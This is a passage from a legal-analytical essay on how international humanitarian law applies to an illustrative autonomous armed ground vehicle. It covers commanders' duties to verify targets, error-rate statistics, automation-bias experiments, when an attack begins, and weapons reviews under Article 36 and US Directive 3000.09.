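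The ICRC had already called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating. During the conference, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

Russia, by contrast, told the preparatory committee that humanitarian law already applied in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its form. It also argued that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. According to the extract from the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the United States joined Russia in opposing a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

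The existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover the armed ground vehicle, so a treaty that merely repeated them would add little. But those rules do not fix how long the vehicle may run, how far it may travel or how often it may fire. States that want such limits to bind every force alike, as the 30-day and 120-day limits for mines do, need a new rule, because judging each attack on its facts will not produce them.

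The convention decides by consensus, so the two governments did not need a majority. Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank during the last night. On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol". By about two in the morning, the text was that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

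The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward, in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The mandate does go beyond the previous one, since the group had only been formulating elements and states have now agreed to draft an instrument. But they have not settled whether the instrument will be binding, and any one state can block a binding one. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that separately consented to it. The Geneva talks therefore impose no legal duty on a commander who activates the armed ground vehicle today.

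Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention, a step Russia has called counterproductive. States did this for mines when Amended Protocol II fell short of a ban. Those that wanted a ban negotiated the Ottawa Convention among themselves in little more than a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and their commanders can still lay anti-personnel mines in fenced areas.

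## What a commander must know before activating the weapon

A captain whose orders confine the armed ground vehicle to low speed, stable ground and good weather still has to decide whether a particular valley on a particular morning fits that description, and what the vehicle will probably do there. Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I governs this decision. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must:

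- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives which the Protocol allows them to attack;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians;
- refrain from launching the attack if they should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify is also customary law, so it binds American and Israeli commanders even though their governments never joined the Protocol. Britain's military manual extends the duty to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

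### "Everything feasible"

Amended Protocol II defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Several states gave "feasible" the same meaning when they ratified Additional Protocol I. A stricter version of the ICRC's draft of Article 57 would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military objectives. The British delegate objected that this was an unrealistic absolute duty, and the Belgian delegate said that a duty about precautions could concern only the means an attacker uses, not the result. The conference instead required attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. Whether a commander has breached the duty to verify therefore depends on whether they made every feasible check, not on whom the weapon hit.

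How much checking is feasible depends on the time and resources available to the commander. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider the reconnaissance available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and the risk to their own troops of gathering more. For example, a captain with a small observation drone and two free hours can look over the whole valley before activating the vehicle, which would not be feasible if the captain's position were about to fall.

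Courts then ask what a reasonable attacker would have believed. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, the appeal judges asked in 2019 whether the attacker, given the circumstances and the information available, could reasonably have believed that the target was contributing to military action. This test does not hold commanders to information that emerged only later, but it does require more than a guess. In the earlier case of Pavle Strugar, a general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence that enemy troops were inside the walls. They found none, and they did not accept an assertion that there might have been some.

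A commander's decision is judged on the information the commander could reasonably have obtained, from any source, at the time. That includes a weather limit printed in the unit's orders, even if the commander did not read it, but probably not a limit recorded only in a classified review that nobody passed on. The committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia added that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, so a commander cannot rely on ignorance that better organisation would have prevented. Whether a commander who should have known of a limit also commits a crime depends on the mental element of the offence.

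### The weapon, the place and the gap between them

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, a stored description of a type of target based on features such as shape, heat or radar signal. According to the ICRC, a correct strike depends on the profile fitting the legal definition of a military objective, the sensors detecting the right features, the software and mechanism responding properly, and the shot landing where it should. A commander watching a demonstration can see whether the shots land where they should, but cannot see what the profile contains.

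Sari's two examples show why the profile matters. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on the source of any that match its library of hostile air-defence radars. The signal is also what makes the radar a target. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, carries software that learns what a type of target looks like. Appearance is only a proxy for military status, so the software's reliability depends on how closely the two are connected.

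The armed ground vehicle has the same weakness as the bomb. Suppose its profile for a combatant is an upright figure carrying a long, thin object at waist height. That profile fits a rifleman, but it also fits a farmer with a hoe. A captain who knows only that the vehicle "recognises combatants", and not what the profile is, has no reason to check whether it is planting season, when farmers are likely to be in the fields.

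The commander also has to know what kind of errors the weapon makes. If rain makes an autonomous vehicle overlook enemy soldiers, the problem is a military one, but if rain makes it mistake civilians for soldiers, activating it among civilians may be unlawful. A reviewer's note that "performance degrades in rain" could mean either. The commander must also know how the weapon responds to countermeasures, because a vehicle that shuts down when someone jams its navigation is less dangerous to civilians than one that keeps operating in the wrong place.

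A commander first needs to know which people and objects in the area might resemble a target. The ICRC notes that a weapon designed to recognise a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one, but a weapon designed to recognise utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike families fleeing in similar trucks. The commander also needs to know the terrain, because it affects how much of a person the sensors can detect and for how long. An enemy who has learned the weapon's target profile can also put decoys beside a house, or send out fighters without the features the weapon uses to identify targets.

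All this information goes out of date. A target can lose its military status while the weapon is searching, as the bus does when it no longer carries soldiers. Civilians may also move next to a target after activation, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The captain may see an empty road at dawn, but children walk to school along it at eight.

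Finally, the commander has to compare conditions at the deployment site with those in the trials. Some differences are easy to spot because the certified operating conditions mention them. But "good weather" could cover both an overcast noon and a low winter sun shining straight into the camera, so the commander needs to know the range of light, rain and temperature in which the testers ran the vehicle.

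Other differences will not appear among the certified conditions because the testers never thought to vary them. Suppose every civilian in the trials was an adult actor walking across a firing range with empty hands. The approval would not rule out using the vehicle in a village where people carry tools, push bicycles and herd goats. The captain could meet every certified condition and still be using the vehicle among people unlike any in the trials. Only somebody who knows how the testers ran the trials can tell the captain that this difference exists, though a legal adviser can then point out that it matters.

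### Every possible strike or a reasonable forecast

Whoever activates the weapon cannot know whom it will attack, so the ICRC concludes that the commander must assess in advance "any and all possible strikes", across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, whoever or whatever might trigger them. It reasons that only people can make the legal assessments, and that activation is their last chance to do so. The ICRC therefore considers each attack to start at activation. Boulanin and colleagues agree, because from that moment anybody in the area who fits the target profile is in direct danger, as when a soldier lays a mine.

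Before activating the weapon for an hour in one valley, a captain has to consider many possible strikes. A farmer may cross the field in the fiftieth minute, an enemy soldier may drop a rifle and raise both hands, or a medic may run towards the wounded. The ICRC limits the task to changes that are relevant and "reasonably foreseeable". But it thinks that commanders can manage this only under tight limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes, since each limit leaves fewer possible strikes to consider.

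The ICRC also expects the commander to know the alternatives. A built-in feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If the captain could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene before each strike, and this would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require the captain to use it. The captain may therefore need to know about the guided missiles in the next unit as well as the vehicle.

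On a less demanding view, a reasonable forecast is enough. Boulanin and colleagues say that a user needs "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects, which can be read as a standard for the operation as a whole rather than for each conceivable strike. At the 2019 workshop behind their report, some experts held that technology sets the only limit on autonomy. On that view, a user who has properly chosen a capable weapon need only take feasible precautions against incidental harm. Marco Sassòli, a scholar whom Sari cites, accepts that commanders may be far from the attack in time and place if they set the parameters and make sure the machine has the information to apply them. A captain could then activate the vehicle based on predictions that few civilians will enter the valley and that the vehicle rarely mistakes civilians for combatants.

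Sari's article does not support the forecast view, although it rejects the ICRC's claim that only people may make the legal assessments. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law classes the target as a military objective, and confirming that the particular person or object about to be struck is that target. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as specific people and things. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without having verified that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. At activation there is no object in front of the sensor yet, so no forecast, however good, can complete the verification.

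The same argument counts against the ICRC, because assessing every possible strike in advance does not identify a specific target either. Sari argues that if only people may carry out the legal part of verification, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, a position the ICRC does not take. Sari would let the machine complete the verification after activation, provided it meets the legal standard that applies to people. But where people could feasibly verify the target with greater confidence, Sari would generally require them to do so.

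Sari's reading of the text is persuasive, but it leaves open what the captain must do, since the law places no duties on the vehicle. After activation, the captain must still call off an unlawful attack if there is a radio link to the vehicle, but without one nothing further is feasible. Before activation, the captain can judge whether the vehicle will verify its targets well enough in that valley. Sari asks whether a reasonable commander would accept the level of confidence at which the machine treats a match as a target. The ICRC says people must assess whether the machine's processes are "sufficient" for the attack to comply with the law. On either account, the commander needs to know how often the vehicle will be wrong in that place and weather.

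The commander also needs to know what the vehicle does when civilians are near a genuine target. Sari notes that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage until the weapon has selected its target. The vehicle could send its sensor data to a person who makes that judgment, but it cannot do so in a valley where communications are jammed. It could make the judgment itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current systems cannot do this. Or it could hold fire whenever it detects a civilian nearby. If the vehicle does none of these, the commander has to be confident before activation that no strike could cause excessive civilian harm, which in practice means keeping the vehicle away from civilians.

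### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose that testers put the armed ground vehicle through 300 encounters with people playing civilians, and it did not wrongly attack any of them. (All figures in this example are invented.) The true error rate could still be about 1%. As with the vehicle's boundary runs earlier, after *n* independent encounters without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1%. The rate may be far lower, but 300 encounters are too few to establish that. To be equally confident that it is no higher than the one in 500 assumed earlier for the market square, the testers would need about 1,500 encounters without an error.

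A cautious captain therefore plans on 1%. Suppose also that the vehicle detects and attacks 95% of the combatants it meets, and that rain raises the error rate for civilians to 5%. The table shows what would happen if each person passed the sensors once.

| People who pass the sensors | Weather | Combatants attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilians as a share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
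| 1,000 combatants, 100 civilians | Dry | 950 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 combatants, 100 civilians | Rain | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 combatants, 5,000 civilians | Dry | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 100 combatants, 5,000 civilians | Rain | 95 | 250 | 72% |

The vehicle is equally accurate in both dry rows, yet the share of strikes that hit civilians rises from one in a thousand to one in three. An error rate of 1% is the chance that the vehicle attacks a given civilian, not the chance that a given strike is wrong, which depends heavily on the ratio of civilians to combatants. In the rain, nearly every strike still hits a combatant when combatants outnumber civilians by ten to one, but most strikes hit civilians when civilians outnumber combatants by fifty to one.

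The law sets no maximum failure rate, so the closest comparison is with the standards of certainty that governments have adopted for verifying targets. Sari collects these standards, which vary widely. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, a standard that many lawyers reject as unrealistic.

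In the dry village, 66% of strikes hit combatants. That average passes the Norwegian test, but few people would call it reasonable certainty. In the rain the figure falls to 28%, which fails even the Norwegian test. The comparison is rough, because these standards apply to each target separately and the vehicle's confidence may vary between targets. The standards also suit a soldier making one decision better than a machine that repeats the same kind of error thousands of times. In the dry village the vehicle would attack fifty civilians, and no reasonable commander could accept that merely because its other 95 strikes were correct. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A commander applying it needs to know the expected number of civilians attacked as well as the percentage of strikes that hit combatants.

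### The figures a reviewer should supply

The commander's own reconnaissance has to provide the ratio of civilians to combatants, but only the people who tested the vehicle can provide its error rates. They need to report the rates for combatants and civilians separately. Suppose a vehicle detects 95% of combatants and misidentifies 1% of civilians. If the trials used equal numbers of each, it is right 97% of the time. A reviewer could truthfully certify it as "97% accurate", but the captain would learn nothing from that figure about the difference between the desert and the village.

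Each rate should come with the number of encounters it is based on, broken down by condition. If only 30 of the 300 encounters took place in rain, the clean record shows only that the error rate in rain is below about 10%, and if none did, it provides no evidence about rain. The captain should also know who played the civilians, because 300 passes by the same ten actors are much weaker evidence than one pass each by 300 different people.

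If the commander can adjust the vehicle's confidence threshold for firing, the reviewer should report the detection and error rates at each setting. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the detection rate for combatants from 95% to 60% and the error rate for civilians from 1% to 0.1%. In the dry village, the vehicle would then attack 60 combatants and five civilians, and the civilian share of strikes would fall from 34% to about 8%. That is still a poor result, but knowing the rates lets the captain choose between military effect and civilian safety.

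Few captains will do this arithmetic under fire, so the reviewer could do it for them. At an error rate of 1%, one strike in ten hits a civilian once civilians outnumber combatants by about eleven to one. At 5%, the same share is reached with only about two civilians per combatant. A card listing these ratios for dry and wet weather would replace a vague condition like "low civilian presence" with one a drone pilot could check. Someone would still have to decide what share of strikes hitting civilians is acceptable, since one in ten is arbitrary.

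A unit with no test data for rain could sometimes collect its own. It could unload the gun, park the vehicle beside a track in the rain, and have soldiers in civilian clothes walk past while the vehicle records when it would have fired. Sixty passes with no recorded decision to fire would put the error rate below about 5%. If the unit has a free afternoon and plans to use the vehicle near civilians, this test is arguably a feasible precaution, in which case Article 57 would require it.

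### Whether people rely less on a system when they know its limits

A commander who receives all these figures may still trust the machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how much a description of a system's testing changes people's reliance on it. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten images in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or as still in testing.

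Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. This group changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds, so the description made almost no difference to them. In the paper's summary statistics, the overall switching rates are about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

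The cadets' response to the description is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to tell commanders about a weapon's limits. But the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the advisers described as well tested, which the cadets trusted, were no more likely to be right. A commander who takes a certificate at face value is in the same position if the weapon was barely tested.

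Cadets were also less likely than the public to follow bad advice. They switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, where they could check the answer themselves, compared with 9.0% for the public. For only those easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also knew more about AI, did better during practice and took the test three years after the public did, and the comparison cannot fully separate these causes.

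The opposite mistake is to reject a machine that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues count about 45% of the easier rounds in both groups as rejections of correct AI advice. This figure probably overstates the distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The danger is still real. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

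An earlier study with the same task suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make over-reliance on it worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and scored their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. The description of the system's testing also had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general. The study did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so it cannot prove that knowledge caused the difference, but it gives reason to doubt that a one-hour briefing on the vehicle would make a captain more careful.

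A standing warning is not a reliable remedy either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another team's randomised online experiment, which gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and estimating numbers from images. The team tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad, and some became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI. A line in the vehicle's manual such as "may be unreliable in rain" might have as little effect.

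In both aircraft experiments, participants had the image in front of them and could overrule the adviser each time, whereas the captain decides once, at activation, for every strike that follows. Neither experiment asked people to use a system in conditions different from those it was tested in. The captain may be especially prone to error in that situation, because a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. After thirty faultless missions in dry weather, a captain could come to trust the vehicle without having any information about how it behaves in rain.

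## When conditions change or a mission needs to go beyond them

A captain may send out the armed ground vehicle on a dry morning and see rain arrive an hour later. Another may want to use it despite a forecast of rain all week. In both cases the vehicle ends up outside its certified operating conditions, but the legal questions differ. The captain surprised by rain must decide whether to stop an attack, while the one who plans to operate in rain needs authority and evidence before starting one.

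### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once they can see that the target is civilian or specially protected, such as a hospital, or that the civilian harm is likely to be excessive. Unlike Article 57(2)(a), this provision does not name the people it binds, so it plausibly covers the operator watching a screen as well as the captain. The customary rule, which also binds states outside the Protocol, requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

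Rain is not on that list, and leaving the certified conditions does not in itself oblige anyone to stop. In an empty desert, rain may not endanger anything that Article 57 protects, but in a farming valley it does if it makes the vehicle five times as likely to mistake a farmer for a fighter. Even there, the wording fits awkwardly, because no particular target has turned out to be civilian until the vehicle picks out a farmer. But the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty in Article 57(1) to take "constant care" to spare civilians apply throughout, so a captain who learns that the vehicle can no longer distinguish farmers from fighters cannot leave it running, even if it has not yet targeted a farmer.

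The duty has practical effect only if someone can detect the change and communicate with the weapon in time. A captain with a working radio but no camera or weather report may not know that it is raining in the next valley, and a captain who can see the storm cannot intervene if the enemy is jamming the radio. If the vehicle fires two seconds after it detects a target, a radio link will usually let the captain prevent the next strike but not the current one.

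States disagree about whether the captain must keep watching the weapon. A SIPRI report also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes both positions. Some states and experts, including Venezuela on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, infer from "constant care" that someone must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Others answer that the law requires only precautions feasible at the time. The ICRC holds that attackers must go on collecting information during an attack as far as feasible, and that instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own. It wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons, and says that weapons that do not allow this should destroy or neutralise themselves, with a back-up feature that deactivates them.

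If the captain has a small drone and somebody to fly it, watching the valley is feasible, so even supporters of the feasibility view would require it. The two sides disagree about a vehicle built without any communications link, which supporters of supervision would keep off most battlefields.

### When the attack begins

The duty to cancel applies only to attacks, so it depends partly on when an attack starts. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence" but gives no starting point. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac list several possibilities: programming the weapon, activating it, its arrival in the target area, and its selection of a particular target.

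The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, but dates all of them from activation, the moment the system no longer needs a person. In a 2019 working paper that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote, the United States argued instead that the rules address attacks, and that "the mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all".

The American view makes sense for a warship's automatic defence gun, which the crew may switch on with no missile in sight and switch off days later. Few people would call that an attack. The ICRC's formula also has an odd result. If the attack is the strike but begins at activation, a patrol on which the vehicle never fires contains no attack, so a captain deciding whether to recall the vehicle could not know whether Article 57(2)(b) applied.

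Another approach in the SIPRI report avoids this problem by treating the attack as starting when people come into direct danger. Once the vehicle starts comparing everyone in the valley with its target profile, they are all in danger, whether or not it later fires. Similarly, for mines, Amended Protocol II replaces "indiscriminate attacks" with "indiscriminate use" and defines that as "any placement" of a mine with certain features or effects, so the law applies before anyone steps on it. The danger test also works for a weapon that flies for an hour before it begins to search, because the attack starts when the search does. It is the better test for the armed ground vehicle, though existing law does not clearly adopt it.

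The table shows what the ICRC and American answers mean for a captain in the farming valley when rain arrives after an hour.

| When the attack begins | With a radio link | Without a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| At activation | The attack is under way, and the captain must suspend it if the rain makes it unlawful | The captain cannot suspend the attack, so the question is whether the captain should have allowed for rain at activation |
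| At each strike | There may be no attack to suspend, but the captain must prevent an unlawful next one | Each attack starts when nobody is able to verify the target or stop the strike |

If the captain has a link to the vehicle, the captain should halt it on either view. Without a link, it matters much more when the attack is taken to begin. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. It therefore rejects the argument that, if each strike is a new attack and nobody could feasibly have stopped it, nobody might seem to have broken the rules on precautions. That argument would reward a commander for sending out a weapon that nobody can recall. A defender of the strike-based view could reach a similar result to the ICRC's by saying that the captain "decided upon" all the later attacks when activating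 the vehicle. Either way, the legal assessment goes back to the decision to activate it.

The end of an attack is just as unclear. If the captain halts the vehicle for a 40-minute shower and then releases it, that may be one attack, suspended and resumed, or two. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that a new attack presumably needs new legal assessments, while resuming a suspended one may not, and that new instructions, such as a changed target profile, make the two cases harder to tell apart. Either way, a sensible captain would check the valley again, since farmers who sheltered from the rain may be back in the fields.

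The captain also cannot offset a bad strike against several good ones. In the ICRC's view, an attacker may weigh strikes together only if they are related, for example as parts of an effort to destroy one air-defence system. If the vehicle hits unrelated groups of fighters over six hours, the captain must be able to justify each strike separately, including any that follow the rain.

### Shorter missions and smaller areas

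A captain who cannot recall the vehicle can still limit how long it runs and how far it goes. Suppose it is due to patrol five square kilometres for six hours, and four civilians an hour pass its sensors in each square kilometre, or 20 an hour in all. At the error rates assumed earlier, the captain should expect 0.2 wrongful attacks an hour in dry weather (1%) and one an hour in rain (5%).

Rain begins after the first hour. If the captain has a link and needs ten minutes to notice the rain and halt the vehicle, the expected number of civilians attacked is 0.2 + 1/6, or about 0.37. Without a link, the vehicle continues for five hours in the rain, and the figure is 0.2 + 5, or 5.2. To get back to about 0.37, the captain could:

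- keep the whole area but end the mission after 70 minutes;
- keep the six hours but cut the area to about 0.35 square kilometres;
- run the vehicle for two hours over 1.5 square kilometres.

Even 0.37 may be too many, depending on what the mission would achieve. The comparison shows how much freedom a radio link is worth.

In practice the captain does not know when rain will start. Suppose it is equally likely to start at any moment, at an average rate of once in ten hours, and then lasts all day. A six-hour mission will spend about 1.5 hours in the rain on average, and a three-hour mission only about 0.4. Halving the time cuts the expected exposure to rain by nearly three-quarters, because a shorter mission is less likely to meet rain and has less time left to run if it does, whereas halving the area only halves the number of civilians exposed. When the main worry is changing weather, a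 captain should usually shorten the mission first.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first edition of US Directive 3000.09, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated text of the directive, that the Department of Defense cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no specific limit in hours or kilometres, and the right limit depends on the communications link. Two captains with identical vehicles in neighbouring valleys may need very different limits if only one has a working radio.

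### A convoy under gathering cloud

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has published cases that officers and lawyers can use to test such judgements. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes an imaginary war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and leaves the choice of weapon and the legal answers to the user.

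In one scenario, a Beta supply convoy sets out in low light along a narrow road through farmland. It has two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which carries special munitions or parts for air defences. Alpha does not know which one, and it keeps losing track of the convoy among civilian traffic. It plans to strike the convoy at a canal bridge. Forecasters expect cloud to degrade Alpha's sensors within the hour, but if Alpha waits, the convoy may disperse into a more populated area. Alpha's forces may engage only military objectives that they have positively identified.

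Suppose that Alpha's armed ground vehicle near the bridge carries anti-tank missiles and is certified for low light, but only under clear skies. The commander must first set the target profile, which has to exclude the most valuable vehicle in the convoy because it looks like any other lorry. In one of the compendium's variants, the military trucks also resemble commercial freight, so the profile would have to exclude them too. That leaves the two armoured escorts, and destroying them might stop the convoy without destroying its most important cargo.

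The commander has seen the forecast, so the cloud is a foreseeable change. It is due "within the hour", which could mean in 25 minutes, so setting the vehicle to deactivate after 40 minutes may be too late. If the cloud arrives at 25 minutes, with the convoy five minutes away, a commander with a link to the vehicle must ask whether it can still tell an armoured vehicle from a van, and how many civilian cars are within reach of the blast. Test data may answer the first question, but only somebody watching the bridge can answer the second. If the commander can answer neither, the vehicle should hold fire.

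Without a radio link, the 40-minute timer does not protect against cloud that arrives early. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask users to consider whether the weapon can detect a decline in its own performance and how it responds. If it holds fire when its image quality drops, that partly makes up for the missing link. If it does not, it is safer to wait until an observer can see the convoy approaching the bridge and then activate the weapon for only ten minutes. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the prevailing view among states is that legal assessments must be made closer to the use of force when the surroundings can change and civilians are likely to be present.

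The standard stays the same even if Alpha fears losing the convoy. That fear means Alpha has more to lose by waiting, and a later attack among more civilians might well be unlawful, but Alpha can always let the convoy go. The compendium also raises the possibility of denying Beta the road. A roadblock at the bridge could delay the convoy without requiring a machine to recognise anyone, although it would also delay the civilians who depend on the road.

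### Who may widen the conditions

A captain who plans from the start to use the vehicle in rain needs permission if an order forbids it. Whoever issued the order, or a superior with authority over it, can lift it. But permission does not improve the vehicle's sensors, so it cannot by itself make an attack among civilians lawful. The captain also needs evidence of how the vehicle performs in rain.

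The most dependable option is a new weapons review. It could be narrow, since the reviewers have already approved the vehicle and need only consider rain. If they required 300 clean encounters in rain, as they did for dry weather, a unit that managed 60 passes in an afternoon could supply them in five afternoons. An ally's approval would not replace this review. Buchan cites ICRC guidance that a state acquiring a weapon cannot simply rely on the maker's view of its legality or on another state's evaluation. The ally's test data could still help the state reach its own conclusion.

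An urgent field review would be quicker. Article 36 makes no exception for emergencies, but it doesn't prescribe a procedure. Buchan allows for reviews by battlefield commanders, but doubts their technical knowledge and says they may be unable to reach the engineers who could help. Commanders may also lack the legal expertise, because a full review covers human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war.

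Buchan is writing about reviews of whole weapons. Extending an approved vehicle's weather limit raises fewer legal questions, because rain has little bearing on whether the vehicle complies with an environmental treaty. The technical objection remains, and so does a problem of independence, because a captain who needs the vehicle tonight is badly placed to judge whether it is safe enough. It would be better for the unit to run the tests and for reviewers at home to assess the results.

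The quickest option is to ask the unit's legal adviser. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought an adviser's opinion at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. This view is easier to defend for software written to disable one network on one occasion, because the adviser can consider the tool and its only intended use together. The armed ground vehicle is a harder case because it will go out many times, in many places, and the main uncertainty about it is technical.

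An adviser can still assess a single attack. If a drone has searched the valley and found no civilians, and the unit's own trials in rain went well, the adviser may reasonably conclude that tonight's attack would be lawful. That advice does not certify the vehicle for rain, and tomorrow's attack will need its own advice. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting whose participants made a similar distinction. They wanted users and their lawyers to know the conditions of a review so that they could tell when a weapon needed another review and when legal advice on the operation would be enough.

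### The American waiver

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the under secretary responsible for research before development and the one responsible for acquisition before fielding. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised defensive systems, but only those that target equipment. The armed ground vehicle targets people, so it needs both approvals.

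In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review. The vehicle must still pass the legal review. The law of war still applies, as do the directive's separate requirements to test weapons and to use them consistently with their testing and certification. The waiver removes the check by senior officials on whether the testing was good enough. The lawyers may therefore have to work from thinner evidence than usual, with nobody above them asking for more.

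This clause lets the department introduce a weapon faster, but it does not permit anyone, including a captain in the field, to use the weapon beyond the limits that result from the legal review. Suppose the department fields the vehicle under a waiver after trials in dry weather only. The combatant commander must still use it consistently with those trials, so sending it out in a downpour would be as hard to justify as it would be without the waiver.

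### Updates, new theatres and weapons that learn

A change to the vehicle itself can also take it outside its certified conditions. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. Under that test, modifying defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would require a review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan therefore denies that states must review AI-enabled weapons continuously. Australia's 2024 guide is broader and extends reviews of autonomous weapons from inception through service. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that it reviews a system again after "any change" in its use or capability.

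Software updates show why the two approaches may be closer in practice. A new map display is clearly immaterial, and a new method of recognising combatants is clearly material. But retraining the vehicle to recognise lorries better may make it worse at recognising farmers, and engineers can't tell from the size of the update, so they have to repeat the tests. If the vehicle's error rate rose from 1% to 3%, it would make an average of nine errors in 300 encounters with civilians instead of three. States therefore need something like continuous technical checking to know when a change is material under Buchan's test. The two approaches still differ on how often lawyers must look at the results, and Buchan's answer is reasonable if engineers test every update that could affect how the vehicle selects targets.

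A test that looks only for changes to the weapon may miss a move to a new theatre. The vehicle may be unchanged since it passed its trials on temperate farmland, but people in a mountain province may wear different clothes and carry different tools. Britain's reference to a change in "use" could cover the move. The position under Directive 3000.09 is less certain. It requires a new senior review for "modified versions" of a weapon whose algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Scharre considers this addition "particularly consequential", but an unaltered vehicle in a new province may not be a modified version. Another provision partly fills this gap by requiring officials to monitor whether a change in the operational environment calls for further testing. Since reviewers assess a weapon for its normal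 or expected use, the sounder view is that an approval does not extend to a theatre they never considered, even if the software is unchanged.

The difficulty is greatest with a weapon that learns in the field. Most systems learn during development and then stay fixed until the next update. If the vehicle adjusts itself after each encounter, its behaviour may drift from what the reviewers saw. One proposal is to approve its initial state and review what it has learned at regular intervals. But Article 36 requires review in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. If the vehicle learns a new way of recognising combatants on Monday and the reviewers examine it on Friday, its commander may have used an unreviewed function for four days.

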